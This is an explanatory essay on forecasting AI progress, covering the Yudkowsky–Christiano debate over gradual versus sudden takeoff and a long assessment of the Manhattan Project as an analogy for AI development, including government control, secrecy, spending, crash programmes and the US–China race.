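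Yudkowsky answered that arguments for gradual change often sound plausible and then fail. By his account, Steve Jobs could not find anyone 90% as good as himself to run Apple, although he could choose from billions of people and offer almost any salary. If people of the highest ability are so sparse, leading AI projects might be too. He complained that his opponents applied gradualism to some subjects and not others by a rule nobody could state. He compared this to a man saying that a coin always lands heads on "Heady occasions", but deciding which occasions were Heady after looking at the coin.

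Christiano knew that Yudkowsky would see his comparisons as "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's examples with its own. But he thought future AI was more like thousands of ordinary technologies than like one chief executive's career. Yudkowsky preferred to group AGI with natural selection and human beings, and conceded that this left too few cases for a proper outside view. Christiano asked why modern AI and *Homo erectus* did not belong in that group. If they did, the group would contain many small steps as well as one large one.

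The charge applies to both of them, since nothing in the history of technology determines whether AGI is more like solar panels or the human species. Published lists of past technologies don't settle the question either. A reader of *observed patterns around major technological advancements* objected that its sample relied heavily on AI Impacts' study of jumps and so left out important technologies that had developed gradually.

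The discussion produced some ways to limit the problem. Carl Shulman, another participant, recommended drawing data from as many places as possible and using mathematics to work out what they imply. For example, we should expect some exceptional chief executives if ability follows its usual distribution and large companies multiply the effect of small differences in it. Based on the same kinds of data, he expected the leaders in a new technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers.

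Karnofsky suggested testing a line of reasoning by applying it to other cases. If he accepted more than a 5% chance of a sudden leap in AI because it depended on unknown physical facts, he did not see how he could avoid accepting the same chance for countless start-ups that promise to transform their industries. The investor Peter Thiel had backed several with ambitious plans for physical technologies, and as far as Karnofsky knew, none had come close to its original vision. This is a good test because it makes people apply their reasoning even where the conclusion is inconvenient, although nobody has a complete record of such promises.

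### What AI development had tested by 2026

In 2021 Christiano predicted that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew, and that transformative AI would be "a giant industry rather than an innovation". The second prediction has held up well. By 2026 companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the strongest systems had been developed from the language models of 2021. Shulman's estimate has also held up, since the leading companies' rivals were usually months behind them.

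Bensinger argued that a neglected part of the field might produce AGI in 2026 and reveal that GPT-3 had been on a quite different path. He did not call this likely, but he thought it too plausible to dismiss. It had not happened by December 2026. Yudkowsky had said that GPT-3 was not on a smooth path to AGI, but he granted in a separate conversation, which he and Ngo published, that it was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. That evidence has since become much stronger. Systems of the same general kind, with more computing power and new training methods, produced the mathematical proofs of 2026. This supports Shah's guess that AI would not need anything comparable to totally new physics to get this far.

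It is harder to say whether progress has become less abrupt. METR's figure for the length of software task that AI can complete roughly doubled in the spring of 2026. If it normally doubles every seven months, this was about seven months of progress at once, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. But at that rate the length would double 17 times in ten years, growing more than 100,000-fold. A field that moves so fast can change radically without ever producing a discontinuity by this definition. In 2020 one of Sempere's readers similarly calculated that a secret trillion-dollar AI project, at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million, would have been less than four years ahead of the spending trend.

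The pace also increased during 2026, as Grace's finding about changes in growth rate might have suggested. People who followed the test scores saw the new mathematical results as part of a rapid rise, but the results would have seemed sudden to a mathematician who had paid no attention to AI since 2024, much as large European ships did to the Aztecs.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile remains untested. By 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the leading companies' research, but people still directed the work, so nobody had yet seen what happens when AI systems improve their successors without human help. Faster progress alone would not favor Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's, because Christiano also expected AI to speed up its own development. If one company suddenly took a lead that rivals with similar computers could not close within a few years, that would be better evidence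 for Yudkowsky's view.

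## The Manhattan Project as a model for the development of AI

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Three months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition in AI "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) cites both as examples of a comparison now common in official speeches, policy debates and news reports. Writers have compared AI to at least fifty other things, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials, but she thinks the comparison to nuclear weapons has become the dominant one.

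People who compare AI to the Manhattan Project usually expect governments to take over AI development, the work to become secret, a huge effort to succeed quickly, rival countries to race, and the result to surprise everyone outside the effort. Each forecast depends on a different feature of the wartime project, so some can be wrong even if others are right.

### Government control

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of government control of AI. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to help pay for a trillion-dollar computing cluster. He says he is mainly describing what will happen, whether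 people like it or not.

Aschenbrenner bases this on how the American government came to build the bomb. Few people listened to Szilard's early warnings. As the experimental results came in, most of the scientists concluded that a bomb was possible, and the government then acted. He expects AI to follow the same course, perhaps after a frightening demonstration, such as a system that helps a novice to make a biological weapon. He also points to March 2020, when the US government went within weeks from playing down Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP on it.

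The wartime record supports him less than he suggests. Of the five countries that worked on fission during the war, only the United States paid for a full-scale programme before Hiroshima. The Soviet Union did so soon afterwards. A demonstration seems to have persuaded governments more reliably than expert opinion did, so the case doesn't show that a project is inevitable once the experts agree.

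The most common objection is that private companies are developing AI. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, points out that the main developers, the intellectual property and the investment are all in the private sector. The historian Adam Tooze, in *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"* (2026), calls the wartime project a model of state industrial policy. AI, by contrast, grew out of search engines and advertising algorithms, and technology companies paid for it with their own cash before turning to Wall Street.

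Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners behind the 2024 recommendation for an AGI project, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme "were all contracts with industry", and that an AGI project would work the same way. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* left the project's details to the executive branch. According to MeriTalk, the project was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, which also included multiyear contracts for AI companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies.

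Kuiken is right that companies did much of the work, including DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant. But the government owned the plants and was the only customer. The South China Morning Post argues that in the Genesis Mission, President Trump's AI programme for science, the state has gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant" of technology firms. Aschenbrenner largely accepts this difference. He expects the government's relationship with AI companies to be something like the Pentagon's with Boeing, and notes that this would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon.

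*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* raises a different objection. If AGI is "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of other products, a government can keep its military uses secret without controlling the whole industry. Most military technology works this way. The US Air Force has secret aircraft, for example, but ordinary companies make the aluminium. A commenter on the paper replied that AI differs from electricity or aerospace because training the best systems takes an enormous cluster of computers, which a government could watch and control much as it controls uranium enrichment. This bottleneck would make a takeover practical, but a government could also use it to regulate private companies and leave them in charge.

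By December 2026 nothing like Aschenbrenner's project existed, though his deadline had not passed. Trump had launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. *The United States Officially Launches the Genesis Mission* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, quotes the official description of the mission as comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within ten years by having AI systems read papers, propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate equipment. It is therefore a programme for using AI, whereas Aschenbrenner and the commission had in mind a programme for building AGI.

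The mission is also much less centralised than the Manhattan Project. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four. Groves had one product to deliver and could order his contractors to deliver it. Even so, China-US Focus criticises the mission for trying to steer AI discovery from a national platform, arguing that innovation is naturally decentralised, and adds that the same administration has cut federal research funding.

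### Secrecy and theft

Aschenbrenner expects AGI research to become secret because he thinks China will otherwise steal it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Both argue that companies need the government's help to provide protection such as strict vetting of staff and guarded data centres.

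Software is easier to steal than a bomb. Soviet spies learned a great deal about the American design, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium, and their first test came four years after Hiroshima. A finished AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies it has the same system as its owner. The thief needs chips to run it, but far fewer than the owner needed to train it. Secrecy is therefore more valuable for AI than it was for the bomb, and a single leak is more damaging.

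The wartime history gives little reason to expect secrecy to work for long. Ord regards the fact that a bomb was possible at all as one of the most important secrets, and Hiroshima revealed it. Before then, a government considering a bomb programme risked spending too little and getting no weapon for its money. Afterwards, every government knew that it could get a bomb if it spent enough.

Secrecy can also give information away. According to Ord, Soviet scientists realised that the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government published an official account of the project that was meant to leave out the most sensitive details, but it mistakenly included one sentence about a problem in running reactors. Officials removed the sentence from the second edition, and Soviet readers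 who compared the two editions line by line learned that the problem was important.

By late 2026 AI research had become more secretive, but mostly for commercial reasons. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that companies no longer published their main algorithmic advances as they had a couple of years earlier. But they still sold their systems to the public, so rivals could see what was possible. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the release of a powerful system that anybody can use and improve.

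### The size of the effort

Ord gives two different figures for how much of the American economy the Manhattan Project used at its peak. One is 0.4% of GDP and the other about a two-thousandth, or 0.05%. His own spending figures settle the matter. The programme spent 51% of its $1.83 billion in 1944, and American GDP that year was about $224 billion, so the share was

(0.51 × $1.83 billion) / $224 billion ≈ 0.42%.

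The smaller figure is apparently a slip. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) also use 0.4%, which they put at about $122 billion today. NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme was 0.8%, equivalent to about $244 billion today.

Private companies have already passed both. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (*Fortune*, October 2026) reported that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, for a total of up to about $740 billion. The table compares these plans with the federal money for the Genesis Mission, which *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) puts at more than $5 billion.

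| Effort | Amount at today's scale | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments by July 2026 | Over $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Four companies' planned capital spending, 2026 | $740 billion | 2.4% |

The last two shares use the GDP of about $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's figures imply. The 2.4% is somewhat too high as a measure of AI spending in the United States, because GDP has grown since, the companies also build in other countries, and some of Amazon's spending is on warehouses. But even half of it would be three times the Manhattan Project's share.

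The spending is also large compared with what the United States spent on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate of about $5.5 trillion between 1940 and 1996 in 1990s dollars, or just under $100 billion a year. Prices have roughly doubled since then, which brings the average to roughly $200 billion a year. Four companies planned to spend more than three times that in 2026.

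The workforces are harder to compare. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about one in every 520 American workers, a share equal to about 330,000 people today. Most of the project's workers were not scientists. Ord calculates that building the facilities took about two thirds of both the labour and the money, and that scientific work took only 8% of the budget. AI companies' capital spending similarly goes mostly to data centres and the chips inside them.

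Berg and Ho estimated what a national project could do with this kind of money. They assumed that it would spend $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going on hardware, and that each dollar would buy 30% more computing power every year. By the third year the project would own as much computing power as

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion ≈ $780 billion

would have bought at 2025 prices. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their capacity, they would carry out about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 5,700 times as many as it took to train GPT-4. A second estimate, based on the expected sales of the chip maker Nvidia, came to 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho settled on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend. The computers would need about 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and they thought the government could arrange this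 in time.

Much of the gain would come from merging the companies' computers. Berg and Ho calculate that this alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. The computation in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold each year, so a merger would save roughly one year. In 2026 the four companies spent three times what Berg and Ho had assumed, but the companies competed with one another and used many of their chips to serve customers. Since the companies have already raised the money, a government could now contribute mainly by consolidating their resources.

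### Whether money would bring quick success

The Manhattan Project produced two kinds of bomb within three years of the government's major commitment, and advocates of an AI project hope for something similar. The historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina explained why they doubted this would happen in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019). They thought AI lacked five advantages that the Manhattan Project had. Physicists had worked out the theory beforehand, the goal was clear, war and persecution had gathered the experts in one country, money was almost unlimited, and fear of Nazi Germany kept everybody working.

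They thought AI might attract investment on the Manhattan Project's scale worldwide over several decades, but that view is out of date. The whole wartime programme cost about $30 billion in 2016 dollars, and Amazon alone planned to spend several times that in 2026.

The lack of a theory is a better objection. Martin and Halina argue that a crash programme is much riskier when nobody understands the underlying principles, and nobody understands the principles of intelligence. They somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because physicists in 1942 did not know the critical mass accurately and had not discovered every problem with plutonium. Ord suggests that if the physicists had known about one of those problems earlier, they might have abandoned the plutonium bomb, which in the end worked very well. But the physicists did know how much energy a kilogram of uranium could release, because they had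 measurements.

AI developers have a weaker basis for prediction. They can use earlier systems to predict fairly well how accurately a larger one will predict text, but not which tasks it will be able to do. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this limited foresight was enough for rapid progress, so Martin and Halina were wrong if they meant that large investments would fail without a theory of intelligence. Without such a theory, however, it is still hard to predict what another $100 billion of investment will achieve.

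The lack of an agreed goal causes a similar problem. Everybody at the Trinity test could see that the bomb had worked. According to MeriTalk, the commission defines AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains". But researchers disagree about how to test for this, and a system can be far better than people at mathematics and worse at something else. Without an agreed test, a project's leaders could declare success too early or keep changing the target. Companies that sell AI don't need such a test, because customers will pay for each improvement.

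Some steps also take time regardless of how much money is available. Berg and Ho note that developers need smaller experiments and trial runs before a very large training run, and that GPT-4.5 took longer and far more human effort than OpenAI had expected. Ord distinguishes between "grind", which money and ordinary labour can speed up, and "insight", which depends on a few very able people. Separating uranium was mostly grind, and so is building data centres. The supply of top scientists hardly grew during the war, no matter what governments offered to pay.

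### Crash programmes that disappointed

People remember the Manhattan Project because it worked, so a forecast based on it alone suffers from selection bias. American presidents have compared several other programmes to it before the outcomes were known, and those programmes' results are a fairer test of the analogy.

In January 1971 Richard Nixon called for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom" to conquer cancer. Some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted American death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. In November 1973, during an oil embargo, Nixon promised to end the country's dependence on foreign energy by the end of the decade "with the determination of the Manhattan Project", but the United States imported more oil in 1979 than in 1973.

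In May 2020 another president, Donald Trump, compared the American Covid vaccine programme to the Manhattan Project. The comparison turned out well, as regulators authorised two vaccines that December.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest precedent for an AI crash programme. The Japanese government started it in 1982 and gave it ten years and about $400 million to produce computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Its engineers built working machines that carried out many logical steps at once, but conventional computers improved so fast that hardly anyone wanted the new machines. The planners had committed early to one approach, based on rules of logic, whereas the successful systems of the 2020s learn from examples. The Manhattan Project avoided this danger by paying for several methods of separating uranium at the same time.

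These cases fit Martin and Halina's argument reasonably well. Vaccine researchers already knew which part of the virus to target from earlier work on related viruses, while cancer researchers in 1971 did not know the basic causes of most tumours. But the push for energy independence failed even though engineers knew how to drill for oil and build nuclear power stations, so understanding the technology is not enough for success. Four famous programmes are too few to give a success rate, but they do show that a programme promised as another Manhattan Project can fail.

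### The race

American scientists built the bomb believing they were in a race with Germany. Aschenbrenner expects a similar race with China, in which a lead of months could be decisive. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume they will be surprised by how far China has advanced, and that he would rather the US government had AGI first.

The German bomb project counts against this reasoning, since it was nowhere near success. Common Dreams argues that the Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had largely disappeared. The American military responded to the Fifth Generation project in 1983 with a ten-year programme, which spent about $1 billion and also failed to produce the machine intelligence it had promised. In both cases, fear of a rival was enough to start a programme, whether or not the rival was close to success.

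AI scholars mostly avoid the term "arms race". *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and found broad agreement that AI is too general a technology for the term to fit. Some of those scholars write about a technology race instead. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can increase the danger, because it makes developers willing to release less mature systems sooner. In the model, the danger is especially high when competitors are closely matched.

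Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a stronger objection in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want to race assume that the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would have a decisive military advantage. If that is true and the Chinese government knows it, China has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it succeeds. Racing also leaves less time to make sure people can control the system. The assumption that motivates the race therefore also makes it extremely dangerous, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would do better to cooperate.

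In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI. Hatz explains that they borrow the logic of nuclear deterrence. Each power could disable the other's most important computing centres, so neither would dare to try for superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would be visible from space, whereas Germany could not reach the Manhattan Project's plants during the Second World War, and for most of the war its government did not know how important they were.

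Aschenbrenner answers that a clear lead would give the United States time to deal with safety problems, time it would not have with China close behind. The years after 1945 are a partial test of this claim. *A Parable of Elites and Takeoffs* retells them as a story about an unnamed technology, in which experts expect a rival to need at least another decade and the rival takes half as long. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the United States to use its monopoly to force inspections on the Soviet Union, but the government did not. One reader replied that the United States still had more bombs and better ways to deliver them for several years after the Soviet test, and was right not to use them. A government may therefore be unwilling to use an advantage that looks decisive.

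By late 2026 American and Chinese companies were competing, with the best Chinese systems some months behind. This part of the forecast has held up better than the prediction of government control, but the competitors are mostly businesses. Nobody had reason to suspect Oppenheimer of trying to keep out competitors, but Tooze notes that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and called for control over the pace of development, people immediately suspected them of protecting their companies' position.

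### Whether outsiders would be surprised

Eliezer Yudkowsky put "a significant chunk" of probability on a future in which outsiders see little sign of AGI before its equivalent of Hiroshima. He argued that even an expert outside the wartime project might have thought nuclear energy was fifty years away when Fermi's reactor was already running in Chicago.

In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, Aird replied that the bomb was a military secret from early on, while companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI led AI research and were, if anything, too open about it. He also thought Yudkowsky understated how many people knew about the bomb, since Soviet leaders knew about both the American and the German programmes. Yet Harry Truman learned of it only on becoming president, after nearly three months as vice president.

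A new Manhattan Project would be much harder to hide. By Ord's figures, the original project cost less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war, or nine days' worth of fighting, whereas the same share of GDP today would be about an eighth of the American defence budget. Aschenbrenner doesn't want such secrecy. He thinks Congress would have to approve the money, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders.

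However, openness has not prevented surprise. The forecasters who gave low probabilities to AI's results in mathematics could read the research papers and use the systems. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right about surprise, but secrecy was not the main reason for it. He expected that no sign short of AGI itself would convince everybody, and in 2026 people still disagree about when AGI will arrive, which is consistent with that.

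### Other comparisons and their forecasts

Martin and Halina suggest comparing AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal, began in the private sector and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Nobody could point to a single day on which the grid succeeded. Its effects were enormous but spread across the whole economy.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They distinguish inventing a method from building products that use it, and both from the slower process of people adapting their work to it. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By about 1920 they supplied more than half. Replacing a steam engine with a motor brought little benefit until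 factory owners rearranged their buildings and machines. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, however quickly its abilities improve.

Critics of this comparison have noted that AI can help people adopt AI, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. By 2026 AI was doing much of the work of professional programmers, only a few years after the first useful programming assistants appeared. Programming may be exceptional, because programmers already work entirely on computers and can quickly test the results. Hospitals and courts have more reason to adopt AI slowly.

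Tooze thinks the danger now discussed in AI resembles the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s more than the first atomic bombs, which could destroy cities but not civilisation. He prefers to compare AI to *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film about an accidental nuclear war, combined with films about greed on Wall Street. The comparison draws attention to risky bonds and fragile financing, which have no counterpart in the Manhattan Project, which the US Treasury paid for.

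| Comparison | Who would be in charge | Expected pace | Danger it emphasises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A government | A few years | A rival finishes first |
| Electricity | Many companies, later under regulation | Decades | Misuse, accidents and unequal benefits |
| Nuclear deterrence | Rival powers that can sabotage each other | As slow as the threats can make it | War over the leading project |
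| A Wall Street boom | Companies and their lenders | Fast while the money lasts | Greed, and a financial collapse |

The comparisons describe different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Developers could build much more capable systems within a few years, as quickly as the Manhattan Project built the bomb, and most businesses could still take decades to change how they work. A financial collapse could delay both. The comparisons differ more sharply in their political consequences. A government that expects a new Manhattan Project will prepare for secrecy and a race, and if it is wrong, it may start a race when nobody else was racing. A government that expects another electrical grid will write safety standards and train workers, but it may have no plan if AI advances rapidly and dangerously.

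### The bomb as a source of hints

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison by arguing that most of its uses don't require AI to closely resemble the bomb. It supplies terms, such as deterrence, for describing how rivals behave. It encourages people to discuss bold proposals, since governments seriously considered international control of atomic energy after 1945. It also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. People drafting an AI treaty can learn from that failure even if computer chips are not like uranium.

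This defence works for policy ideas but not for forecasts. A warning is useful if it makes people check for a danger, even if there turns out to be none. A prediction that an AGI project will begin in 2027 and finish within three years depends on its causes being similar to those of the Manhattan Project, and researchers have only that one case from which to learn what those causes were. Hatz also notes that as AI advanced, scholars moved from the early history of the bomb to later treaties and safety rules, and suggests that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can study it.

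Ord uses the case in this more modest way, as a source of hints about dangers and strategies that people might otherwise overlook. He diagrams everything a bomb required, separating the steps a country could not avoid from those with alternatives. For example, a country could use either uranium or plutonium, but needed political commitment either way. He also marks how difficult each step was, judged partly by how many countries failed at it. Someone could draw a similar diagram for a new technology and look for a step that every route shares, without assuming that the new steps will take as long as the old ones.

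Ord's most practical hint is that most of the work on AI safety should not wait until developers are close to a powerful system. Some people have proposed waiting because developers will know better by then what the system looks like. Ord disagrees because even the security at Los Alamos could not keep the main ideas from leaking. Rivals would be close behind the leader, which would have very little time to stop and make its system safe. His advice applies even if no government ever takes over AI, because it depends only on close rivals and secrets that are hard to keep.
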